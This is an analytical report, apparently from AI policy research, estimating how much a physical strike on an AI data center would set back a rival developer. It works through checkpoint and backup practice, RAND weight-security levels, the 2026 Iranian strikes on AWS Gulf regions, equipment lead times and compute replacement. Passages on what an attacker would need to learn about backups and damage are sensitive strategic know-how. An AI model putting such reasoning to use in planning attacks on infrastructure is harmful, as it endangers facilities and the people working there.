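- **How good such estimates have been before.** Both camps borrow from the history of attacks on nuclear programs, Abecassis to show that sabotage falls short and Hendrycks and Khoja as a model of repeated preemption. Governments estimated the delay after several of those attacks, and in some cases inspectors or defectors later revealed how the program had actually fared.

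## Whether the model survives: checkpoints and off-site backups

A developer whose data center is bombed may be left without a recent checkpoint, even though developers save checkpoints very often. They do so mainly because chips break, and copies saved for that purpose may be stored in the same building as the chips.

### Why training runs save so often

Most large training runs are synchronous, so all the chips have to work at once for the run to advance. If one chip or server fails, the whole run stops and restarts from the last checkpoint. Any one chip rarely fails, but with tens of thousands of them, something breaks every few hours.

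The best-known public record of interruptions to a training run is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which lists 466 over 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. About 78 percent of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the cluster had 16,384 GPUs and failed about once every three hours. Even so, the run spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

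Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) estimates one failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of that many GPUs. A restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training. The paper's solution is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each a group of thousands of GPUs with its own full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its replica drops out while the others keep training, and it later copies the current state from a healthy replica. In a test on about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80 percent.

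*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that automated tools at the Chinese company found 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 less obvious ones in three months. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs still spent up to 97 percent of its time on useful work.

According to these records, developers lose parts of their clusters every day and keep training. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) that even the slightest disruption to an AI data center can have long-term consequences for training. An attacker who learned that a run had stopped would therefore know very little about how far the developer had been set back.

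### How often to save

Saving takes time, during which the chips may have to wait. A developer that saves too often wastes time on saving, and one that saves too seldom loses more work at each failure. Let *δ* be the time a save takes, *M* the average time between failures, and *T* the interval between saves. The share of time lost is then roughly

cost = *δ*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway through an interval. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

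*T* = √(2*δM*)

J. W. Young published this formula in 1974, and engineers still use it, often with a refinement that John Daly made in 2006. If a save takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then take up about 10.5 percent of the time.

Operators can come close to the optimum in practice. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs where failures came every 56 hours on average and a save took 18 to 32 seconds. The operators first saved every 2.2 hours, about three times the best interval. They later cut this to 81.5 minutes, losing 1.82 percent of their time against a theoretical minimum of 1.72 percent. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the developers of Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, derived an equivalent formula and saved every 48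 minutes.

The formula assumes that failures are random, and it leaves out the time a restart takes. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that restarts can dominate training time on more than 100,000 GPUs. Meta's replicas avoid most full restarts, but Meta still writes the state of the run to permanent storage every 100 steps, or every 33 minutes at about 20 seconds a step. It needs these copies when the whole system goes down at once, the case most like a strike.

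### How large a copy is

According to *MoFa* (2025), a checkpoint contains the model's parameters (its weights), the optimizer states and the seeds of the random number generators. The optimizer is the part of the training software that calculates how far to adjust each weight at each step. It usually does this using running averages from earlier steps, which are the optimizer state. A developer could run the model without these averages, but training would not resume smoothly.

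It is reasonable to assume that a checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight as the chips use it, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages. Real systems vary, and lower-precision arithmetic can reduce the figure. On this assumption, the checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is 14 terabytes, or 112 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second can move it in about 19 minutes.

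| What the developer copies | Size | Time at 100 gigabits per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, 1 trillion parameters | 2 terabytes | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Full checkpoint, 1 trillion parameters | 14 terabytes | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Full checkpoint, 2 trillion parameters | 28 terabytes | 37 minutes | 6.2 hours |

Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with 2 trillion parameters, so the last row is not hypothetical. These times hold only if the developer has the whole link to itself and the storage at both ends can keep up with it.

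Moving the trillion-parameter checkpoint takes 19 minutes, which happens to be the best interval between saves in the earlier example. One fast link could therefore carry each checkpoint to another city before the next was ready. Even the slower link could carry several copies a day. Keeping one copy from each day of a 90-day run would take about 1.3 petabytes (1,260 terabytes), which object storage can easily hold. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes object storage as the backbone of AI data centers.

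So off-site copies are feasible, and cheap compared with the data center. If a developer doesn't have a recent copy, the reason is probably a security rule, an oversight or a decision that the risk was too small to justify making one.

### A failed machine and a lost site

A run can restart from the nearest copy after a machine fails, but if the whole site is lost, it has to restart from the newest complete copy held elsewhere, and any work done since that copy was made is lost. If the developer sends a checkpoint off-site every 19 minutes and each takes 19 minutes to arrive, it loses at most about 38 minutes of work. If it sends one a day, it loses up to a day plus the transfer time, and if it has no off-site copy, it loses the whole run.

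Meta's design gives partial protection. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs spans several nearby buildings, and Meta places different replicas in different buildings, so destroying one building would leave full copies of the model in the others. But those copies are in working memory, which loses its contents when the power fails, and a strike could cut power to the whole campus. Meta also writes checkpoints every 33 minutes to what Salpekar and colleagues call "remote persistent storage", which could be in the next building or in another state.

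The engineering papers from Meta and ByteDance are mostly about failed chips, servers and network links, so they are a poor guide to how far away developers keep their backups. The government guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* does cover larger disasters, advising organizations to prepare for disaster recovery and to use backup storage that nobody can alter. Amazon's permanent loss of customer data after the Gulf strikes suggests that not everyone who rents computing power has a second copy. A developer may also have a copy that it has never tried to restore at another site. According to Bloomberg Government, companies have had few real opportunities to practice switching from one data center to another.

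Young's formula roughly estimates how often a developer might send copies off-site if it considered only efficiency. If each copy pauses training for one minute and the developer expects to lose a site once in ten years, the best interval between copies is about 54 hours. If it expects to lose one within a year, the interval falls to about 17 hours. These inputs are invented, and copying in the background could pause training for much less than a minute. Still, even a developer that considers an attack unlikely has reason to send a copy off-site every few days.

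A strike on the training site would rarely erase a model already in wide use, because every data center that serves the model to customers has to hold its weights. A model still in training is more vulnerable, and so is a finished model that the developer has not yet deployed anywhere else.

### Secrecy against redundancy

Each extra copy of a model's weights is another that could be stolen. RAND's (2024) report on protecting them proposes five security levels, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. From the third level up, developers keep weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and no more than 20 people are able to make one.

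The fourth level would rule out routine backup over a network. Hardware would limit the data leaving the protected site to, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For 2 terabytes of weights, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so a single 14-terabyte checkpoint would take 140 years to transfer. RAND would allow several protected sites, each with a copy, but the developer could not keep copies of a changing model up to date over such a connection.

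At the fifth level, no more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave an isolated network by any means. RAND makes an exception for weights inside special tamperproof devices, but knew of no such device. There would be no way to recover a lost key, so data encrypted with it would be "lost forever". RAND ranks security well above availability at this level, which it considered out of reach in 2024.

RAND's report is about theft and does not cover protecting a model's availability. The limits it describes are ways to keep a model secret, and it does not advise on how to balance secrecy against the risk of losing the model.

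*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for the fifth level that include availability as an objective alongside secrecy and integrity. Systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to one facility. Any transfer above an enclave's bandwidth limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft speculates that sites training a model together could exchange updates this way once a day. If couriers can do that, they can presumably deliver a daily checkpoint too, and losing a site would set training back by a day or two. But the facility receiving the checkpoint would have to meet the same requirements, and there may be very few such facilities.

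The conflict is likely to be sharpest when a company is close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029, mainly for such a company, which they expect to get more of its models' value from internal research than from customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to turn to sabotage at about the same stage. A developer could therefore have its best model at very few sites, with slow backups, just when an attack is most likely.

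Encryption eases the problem, because a stolen copy is useless without its key. A developer could spread encrypted checkpoints widely and guard only the keys. The keys would have to survive the strike too, since a backup in another country can't be used if the only key was in the struck building. The network link is harder to secure. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that the terabyte size of the weights makes covert theft more difficult. But a connection that can back up a full checkpoint in 19 minutes could be used to steal the weights alone in under three. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security sites may limit the rate of data going in and out for similar reasons.

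### What a checkpoint does not restore

A checkpoint can record how far the run has got through its training data, but it does not contain the data. Guo and Tomlinson describe collecting good data, tracking where it came from and preserving it as major investments. A developer that lost its prepared data and kept only the raw sources would have to clean, filter and convert them again. It would also need its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practices and a program scores the results. These are easy to copy, but a checkpoint doesn't include them.

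The developer also needs code that matches the checkpoint. ByteDance's engineers describe runs lasting several months in which the data, the algorithms and the engineering keep changing. A checkpoint from March may not load properly into software from May, or may behave differently once it does. A developer that backed up the model every hour but the code only once a month could have a perfect copy of the model and still need days to get it working. The new site would also need suitable chips.

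Experiment records matter more for the next model than for the one in training. Researchers use them to see which ideas worked in small trials and which failed. A developer that lost them might finish its current run on time but then spend months repeating old experiments, which would delay the next model.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that much of the know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's expertise, which makes it hard to destroy by bombing a data center. But the paper's main recommendation for keeping this knowledge secret is to divide it up, limiting where anyone can find a complete insight. Like the advice on weights, this could leave a developer with fewer people and systems to rebuild from.

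### Why a developer might distrust a surviving copy

Some chips produce wrong results without reporting any error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to it, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). A checkpoint saved after such an error may contain it.

On a later run with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven faulty servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million. To find bad machines, Meta's engineers now run the same training steps repeatedly, with the sources of random variation switched off, and compare the checkpoints, which differ only if the hardware is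 faulty.

Deliberate tampering is harder to rule out, because comparing results across machines doesn't reveal training data or code that was malicious from the start. Thiergart and colleagues call reliably detecting malicious data an open research problem, and consider the best available defenses insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. Backup storage that nobody can alter protects a copy only after it arrives, so it also preserves a model that was already compromised.

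A developer might not worry about tampering with its saved copies of the model after an ordinary power failure. After a missile strike, it would have to consider that a government willing to bomb its building might have broken into its network first. It could go back to a copy from before the suspected intrusion and lose the work done since. With enough chips, it could instead continue from the newest copy while a second team tested it. In a close race, many developers would probably risk continuing from the newest copy.

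### What an attacker would need to know

The visible damage from a strike doesn't show how much of a training run was lost. A developer that sent a full checkpoint to another state 40 minutes before the strike, along with the matching code and data, loses less than an hour of work, while one that kept every copy in the building because of strict rules against theft loses the whole run.

To tell the two cases apart, the attacker would have to know when the newest complete copy left the site and whether it included the optimizer state. It would also have to know whether the keys, code and data survived, and whether the developer trusted what it had. This information is in backup schedules, access records and the minds of a few engineers. The attacker might obtain it through a spy or a network intrusion, preferably before the strike. Satellite photographs can't provide it, even if they show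 the storage hall in ruins, because the copies that matter were stored elsewhere.

Without such information, it is safer to assume that a recent copy survived. Copying a checkpoint is inexpensive and developers have strong reasons to save their work, so an attacker could usually expect to destroy the model only if its rival had been careless or unusually strict about secrecy. If a copy survived, most of the delay would have to come from the loss of the building and its chips.

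## How long a struck site stays out of use

The closest real case to an attack on an AI facility is Iran's bombing of Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in 2026. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense institute, calls it the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud arm, initially expected that reconnecting the first building it lost would take several hours. More than eight months later, neither of the cloud regions Iran hit was back to normal.

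### The strikes and the damage

On March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI dates all three to the same morning. However, Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a networking company's log, puts the first errors in Bahrain at 9:56 p.m. Pacific time, which was already March 2 in the Gulf.

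AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. At the first UAE building, the fire department shut off the power and the generators while it fought the fire, and AWS then had to wait for permission to turn them back on, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* later described mechanical failures in the cooling and flooding from the fire suppression systems. AWS's public notices don't include a count of the servers it lost.

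Each region has three availability zones. In the UAE, the strikes disabled zones 2 and 3. Zone 1 kept running, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two zones. In Bahrain, only one zone lost power at first.

The situation at AWS's Bahrain region then got worse. Amazon told Reuters on March 23 that drone activity had disrupted the region (Bensinger 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). Reports of another strike followed at the start of April. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik 2026) cites a Financial Times source who said that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed only that an Iranian attack had started a fire at a company it did not name. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike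 hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In September AWS confirmed that it had lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which made the whole region unavailable.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard was much less reserved, announcing in early April that it had "attacked and destroyed" the Bahrain data center (Ynetnews, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). On July 21 it said that cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). AWS has three sites in the country, so the Guard may have meant two different buildings. If it meant the same one, at least one of its damage assessments was wrong. AWS did not confirm the July strike on its public dashboard (w.media, 2026, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*).

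### How Amazon's estimates changed

AWS posted frequent notices in the first days, and outside services kept copies. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) has the Bahrain notices with the time of each, and Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* has the later notices for both regions.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Region | What AWS expected |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | UAE | "Several hours" to reconnect zone 2 |
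| March 2, 09:03 | Bahrain | "Many hours" |
| March 2, 14:23 | Bahrain | At least a day |
| March 3, 00:22 | Both | A "prolonged" recovery |
| April 30 | Both | Several months |
| September 15 | UAE | No recovery of data held only in zone 2; more news "in the coming months" |
| September 15 | Bahrain | No recovery of data held only in the region; more news in early 2027 |

Within a little over five hours, the estimated recovery time for Bahrain grew from many hours to at least a day. AWS said it had to repair the building, cooling and power systems, coordinate with local authorities and ensure its staff's safety. Until then, it had publicly described the trouble as a localized power issue. The Stack reports that AWS disclosed the drone damage nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption in the region.

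By April, AWS's internal estimates were no more definite than its public ones. *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* (Morales) cites a report of a company memo that listed several zones as "hard down", meaning completely unavailable, and gave no timeline for a return to normal. AWS's public notice of April 30 said recovery would take several months. In the UAE, 37 services were still disrupted that week, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026), and AWS had stopped billing customers there.

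AWS's September notices were about the data and computing resources that customers had kept at its sites in the UAE and Bahrain. The data was lost for good, but AWS had not said that the sites would never reopen. It said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and would support its customers in Bahrain in the long term. Some headlines made the announcement sound more final than it was. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) carried an AFP report that the sites could not be restarted.

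In mid-November, about 260 days after the first strike, Sentivel, which follows AWS's status feed, still listed a major outage in both regions. The September notices were the latest. Since the outage had not ended, 260 days is a minimum for its length.

### Why the first estimates were too hopeful

AWS's first estimate was for restoring power and connections, which is reasonable if the equipment will work once it has electricity. Nobody could test that until the firefighters had left and the building was safe to enter. Water and smoke can ruin equipment that the explosion missed, and engineers may discover the damage only when they inspect the machines or try to start them.

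Bahrain is a poor test of AWS's judgment because its estimate of "at least a day" covered one damaged zone, and the company could not have known that Iran would disable another in April. Zone 2 in the UAE is a better test because AWS's notices mention no second hit on it. AWS estimated a delay of several hours there on March 1, then reported permanent loss of data on September 15. The test is still imperfect because Tom's Hardware reports repeated strikes on AWS sites in both countries without identifying the buildings, so zone 2 may have been hit again.

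An attacker would probably be worse than AWS at assessing the damage. AWS owned the buildings, had the plans and inventories, and could send in engineers, yet it took 198 days to announce that the data in zone 2 could not be recovered. It may have known sooner, since a company has commercial and legal reasons to delay announcing such a loss, but an attacker could not have relied on public sources to learn of it any earlier.

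Those sources also became less informative after the first days. On March 3 AWS stopped posting frequent public updates and began to notify affected customers privately. An analyst who collected status labels automatically would later have recorded two false recoveries. Pingoru's tracker lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, after 50 days, but nine days later AWS described the whole region as unavailable. MongoDB, which runs its customers' databases on AWS, marked the incident resolved on September 3, but its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) explains that the problem was continuing and that the company had changed the label to make its status page easier to use.

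### Why the backups within each region failed

TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says that losing two of the three UAE zones at once broke standard recovery plans, which rely on zones failing independently. AWS gave a similar explanation for Bahrain in September, saying that the damage exceeded what its regional and multi-zone services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

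Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why the design did not help. Suppose that each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of a long outage in a given year, from unrelated causes. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is then

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. Now add a 1 percent chance of a war in which an enemy strikes several zones. The chance of losing two or more rises to about 1 in 100, almost all of it from the war. Adding a fourth zone nearby would do little to reduce it, because the enemy could strike that one too.

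The undamaged zones were also disrupted. On March 2, Kong, a software company with services in Bahrain, tried to move them from the damaged zone to the other two. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that its engineers could not complete the move because critical AWS services in the region were not responding. They set up a limited read-only service in the meantime. Later that day, AWS restored some of the functions needed for such moves in the other two zones. In those first hours, a count of damaged buildings would have understated how much of the region had stopped working.

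A region can also return to partial use without recovering its older data. By March 3, AWS customers in the UAE could save new files to its main storage service and read them back, but full access to older files depended on repairs to the damaged infrastructure. An AI developer in that position could start new work at the site but not continue a training run whose only checkpoints were among the older files.

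Customers with copies in another region did much better. MongoDB expected customers whose databases ran in several regions to notice little or no disruption, but said databases that ran only in the UAE might be completely unavailable. In September AWS said most of its UAE customers had been able to resume work elsewhere, from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

Customers in Bahrain had about a month to leave. AWS began advising them to do so when the first zone failed in March, and it says that most left before the region became unavailable. MongoDB's log shows fairly precisely when that period ended. On March 25 MongoDB still listed only one impaired zone in Bahrain. A day later customers could no longer modify their databases there, and by April 1 they could neither move them nor restore from backups held in the region. How much data each customer lost therefore depended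 on how quickly it acted between the two strikes, as well as on the damage. An attacker that strikes a site again a month later may find that customers have already moved the most valuable files.

For Amazon as a whole, the loss was small. Fortune (2026) carried an early report that the disruption seemed localized and limited, unlike earlier worldwide AWS failures caused by faulty software. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record annual rate of $169 billion, while its Bahrain region was unavailable. Despite the very long outage at the sites, it is hard to find any setback in the company's revenue. A similar outage would do more harm to an AI developer with much of its computing power in one place.

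### What Iran could have known

Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI think that Iran very probably meant to hit the UAE data centers. They consider it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used those sites for military work. Cloud companies don't publish customer lists or the locations where they run each customer's programs, and those programs can move between buildings and countries. Iran would therefore have had little confidence that the strikes would weaken its enemies' armed forces.

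Iran therefore lacked the baseline that a damage assessment needs. It could see smoke, and AWS's public dashboard showed which zones were down. The Stack reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and digital platform stopped working during the outage, and that the bank attributed the failure to regional IT disruption. That was evidence of harm to civilians and businesses, but not of any military effect.

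The Revolutionary Guard told state media that it had attacked partly to find out what role the facilities played in enemy military and intelligence work. If that was true, the strikes were a kind of experiment, in which Iran would cut off a site and watch for military systems that faltered. A visible failure could be evidence that the military relied on the site. Iran would learn very little if it saw no failures, because the military might never have used the site or might have switched to another one within minutes.

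RUSI thinks that Iran had other reasons to strike that did not depend on any of this. The attacks could damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, impose costs on American companies and disrupt daily life. An attacker with those aims can judge its success from the news, but one that wants to delay an AI program can't. It might still have a better idea of what it had hit, because a campus built for a single AI developer is easier to link to that developer than a shared cloud site is to any one customer.

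### Recovery from accidental fires

Accidental fires give some idea of how long recovery takes when another attack is unlikely. In October 2022, a battery fire cut the power to a data center at Pangyo, South Korea, where the messaging company Kakao kept much of its equipment. Most of the servers survived, and Kakao restored all its services in a little over five days.

Recovery took longer at the French cloud company OVHcloud, where a fire in March 2021 destroyed one of four data centers on a site in Strasbourg and damaged part of a second. The company planned to restart the surviving buildings within about ten days. After smoke appeared in the partly damaged building, the company gave up on restarting it and moved the usable servers elsewhere. Some customers lost their data permanently, including some whose backups were on the same site.

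A fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon in September 2025 took more than 600 public systems offline, many because staff shut them down as a precaution. The government expected to need about four weeks to re-create the 96 worst-affected systems at another center. Seven weeks after the fire, it had restored all but a few of the systems. It also lost about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, stored on a shared drive that had no outside copy.

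These recoveries took from days to a few months, far less than in the Gulf. The times aren't strictly comparable, because OVHcloud and the Korean government restored many services by moving them, while the burned rooms stayed out of use for longer. Both also underestimated how long recovery would take, even without a war. AWS's early optimism therefore seems to reflect the ordinary difficulty of judging damage to a data center, made worse by the fighting.

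### Equipment and construction

How long a full repair takes depends on which parts the owner has to replace. Large transformers are mostly made to order, and in 2025 American buyers commonly waited two years or more for one. Switchgear, which controls and interrupts heavy currents, often took a year or more, as did large backup generators. Big chillers usually took several months to a year. These are rough figures for a customer at the back of the queue, so an owner with spares or priority from its supplier could recover much sooner.

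The owner can order everything at once, so the waits overlap. Suppose a transformer takes 24 months to arrive, generators take 12 and chillers take 9, and installation takes three months after the last delivery. The site reopens after 27 months. If the owner has a spare transformer, the generators arrive last and the site reopens after 15 months. If only the chillers need replacing, it reopens after 12. These numbers are invented, but they show how two buildings with similar roof damage could reopen more than a year apart.

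A company that is building many data centers can also take equipment meant for one of them to repair the struck site. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, according to Haranas, so it was presumably receiving a lot of electrical and cooling equipment throughout the year. Using some of it in the Gulf would shorten the outage there but delay a new site elsewhere. An analyst who watched only the repaired building would then underestimate how far the strike had set back the whole program.

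Replacement servers could also be scarce. In its report on the April notice, Tom's Hardware warned that chip shortages might slow Amazon's repairs unless the company had spare machines in stock. The number of surviving accelerators matters especially at an AI site, because they are expensive and the owner can move them to another building, as OVHcloud did with its servers.

Construction times give a rough upper limit on repair times, since an owner that can't save the building can start again. The 122 days reported for Colossus 1 did not include constructing a building, because xAI installed the computers in an existing factory. An owner whose walls and roof are mostly sound may be in a similar position after a strike. An owner that has to clear rubble, investigate the damage and design a new building should expect closer to Abilene's two years, or longer if the transformers arrive late.

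By mid-November the Gulf regions had been out of normal service for more than twice as long as xAI reportedly needed to build Colossus 1. Engineering alone probably doesn't explain the delay. Tom's Hardware pointed out in the spring that starting repairs was risky because the truce was uneasy and fighting could resume. Iran claimed another strike in July. In *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, Markovic (2026) thought further attacks on AWS's sites in the region were likely. An owner facing that risk may sensibly leave a building empty even if repairs would take only four months.

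The danger can hold back new sites too. In September, Tom's Hardware reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that plans for the UAE's 5-gigawatt AI complex had stalled (*AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of its capacity but had signed no lease more than a year after the announcement. The war is a plausible reason, though such deals can also stall over price or export rules.

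The Gulf outage is weak evidence of how long a determined government would take to reopen its main AI site. AWS was running a commercial service in two small markets, and most of its customers had already left. A government that thought it was in a race for superintelligence might continue repairs despite the danger, pay any price for transformers and take chips from less urgent projects. It would also have more reason to expect another attack, since the site would be more important to its enemy.

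Repairs also become less urgent as customers move their work elsewhere. In its March statement on Bahrain, Amazon said that a large number of customers were already operating successfully from other parts of the world. An attacker that saw the building still in ruins eight months later might conclude that it had done lasting harm to its rival, even though the rival had found enough computing power at other sites.

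## How fast a rival replaces lost computing power

An AI developer that loses a data center can move accelerators from its own less urgent work within days, and may be able to rent or commandeer someone else's within weeks. If no single cluster is big enough, it can try to combine several. Installing chips it has already bought usually takes longer, and getting new ones from the factory takes longest.

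### Chips the developer already runs

Most accelerators can both train and run models, so a rival's quickest option is to serve fewer customers and use the freed chips for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $2 billion on inference and $5 billion on research. Only a minority of the research money went to final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, which a developer can postpone.

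Suppose a developer uses 37 of every 100 chips to serve customers and 63 for research, as a 2026 model of such attacks assumes. A strike destroys 40 of the 100, about the share that one site of record size might hold. If the developer stops serving customers, it can use the remaining 60 for research, only about 5 percent fewer than before.

A commercial developer that wanted to keep its customers would probably free only some of its chips, by limiting how much each customer could use or moving customers to a smaller model. A government that thought it was in a race for superintelligence might go much further.

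The freed chips may also be in the wrong places, because developers often serve customers from many clusters, some too small for a large training run. Developers can partly solve this by moving experiments to the scattered chips and using the cluster where the experiments had been for the large run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, also suits scattered chips, because much of the work is running the model to produce attempts.

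### Other people's chips

Cloud companies have little reason to leave expensive accelerators idle, so a developer in a hurry usually has to displace another customer. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon that let it start using some computing power at once, with the full capacity due by the end of 2026. However, Anthropic's use of Colossus 1, which a competitor built and owns, suggests that even a rival company may let a developer use a whole site if the terms are good enough.

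A government could also compel companies to supply the replacement computing power. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill orders for national defense before other orders. Using it to give one developer most of the country's accelerators would be a much larger step, but a missile strike on American soil might make that politically possible.

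Borrowed chips are most useful if the developer's software already runs on them. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so it could move to any of the three fairly easily. A developer that had used only one kind might need weeks or months to adapt its code before another kind worked well.

### Several sites in place of one

Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to train across several sites, which is difficult because the sites must exchange so much data. In ordinary training, all the chips must combine their adjustments to the model after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means exchanging about 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds in one direction at 100 gigabits per second. If each step takes 20 seconds, as in Meta's large runs, chips that waited for the transfer would work for only 20 of every 180 seconds, or 11 percent of the time.

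A developer can install a faster connection between sites or exchange data less often. At 800 gigabits per second, the exchange takes about as long as the step and can partly overlap with it. Long-distance fiber can carry that much if the fiber and the equipment at both ends are already in place. To exchange data less often, each site can train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. Google DeepMind researchers introduced a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023 and tested it with 500 steps between exchanges. At 20 seconds a step, the sites would train for 2.8 hours between exchanges, and the 160-second wait would add only 1.6 percent to the training time. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training somewhat less efficient. Most published tests have also used models much smaller than the leading ones.

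Large developers have already trained models across multiple sites. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in multiple data centers. That November, Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated fiber network so that they could work on the same job. A developer joining three rented clusters in the weeks after an attack would not have to invent the technique, but it would probably have slower links and more faults than these planned projects, which had purpose-built connections.

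### Chips in storage and on order

At the end of 2025, about 4 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet in service, and some of them were waiting for data center space. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that autumn that his problem was now a shortage of powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than a shortage of chips. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two new data centers in Santa Clara, California, were standing empty because the local utility could not yet supply them with power. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes energy supply as a constraint on American companies that want to build large data centers.

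Spare chips help a rival most if it has somewhere to put them. If water ruins the servers in a hall whose power and cooling still work, the rival might replace them from storage within weeks. If the hall is destroyed, the rival can't use its spare chips, or any it salvages from the ruins, until it has another hall. An analyst who counted only the spare chips would therefore overestimate how fast the rival could recover.

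New production is the slowest source of replacements for a developer with no chips already on order. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory, and packaging, testing and assembly into servers take more time. But a developer that ordered chips a year ago will keep receiving them after a strike. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would grow by about 1.7 million in the first month. A site of record size, with half a million H100-equivalents, would equal about nine days of that growth.

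No single developer gets all of that growth. A developer with 1.3 million H100-equivalents, growing at the same rate, would need a little over three months to add another half a million. This is a reasonable first guess at how long ordinary deliveries would take to replace the computing power lost with its largest site, provided the deliveries continue and it has somewhere to install the chips.

### The arithmetic of a growing stock

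Let *C* be the capacity just before a strike, *d* the number of months in which capacity doubles, and *f* the fraction destroyed. If new chips keep arriving on the original schedule, then after *t* months

capacity = *C* × (2^(*t*/*d*) − *f*)

The loss stays the same size while the planned capacity keeps growing. The lag is how far back the original schedule had the capacity that the developer has now:

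lag = −*d* × log₂(1 − *f* × 2^(−*t*/*d*))

| Doubling time | Share destroyed | Lag at once | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 24 months | Time to regain the old capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 90 percent | 33 months | 7.2 months | 2.7 months | 9.3 months |
| 7 months | 90 percent | 23 months | 3.2 months | 0.9 months | 6.5 months |
| 7 months | 50 percent | 7 months | 1.7 months | 0.5 months | 4.1 months |

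The initial lag can be much longer than the recovery time. In the second row, the strike leaves the developer with the capacity it had 23 months earlier, but it regains what it lost in 6.5 months because it now receives far more chips each month than it did two years ago.

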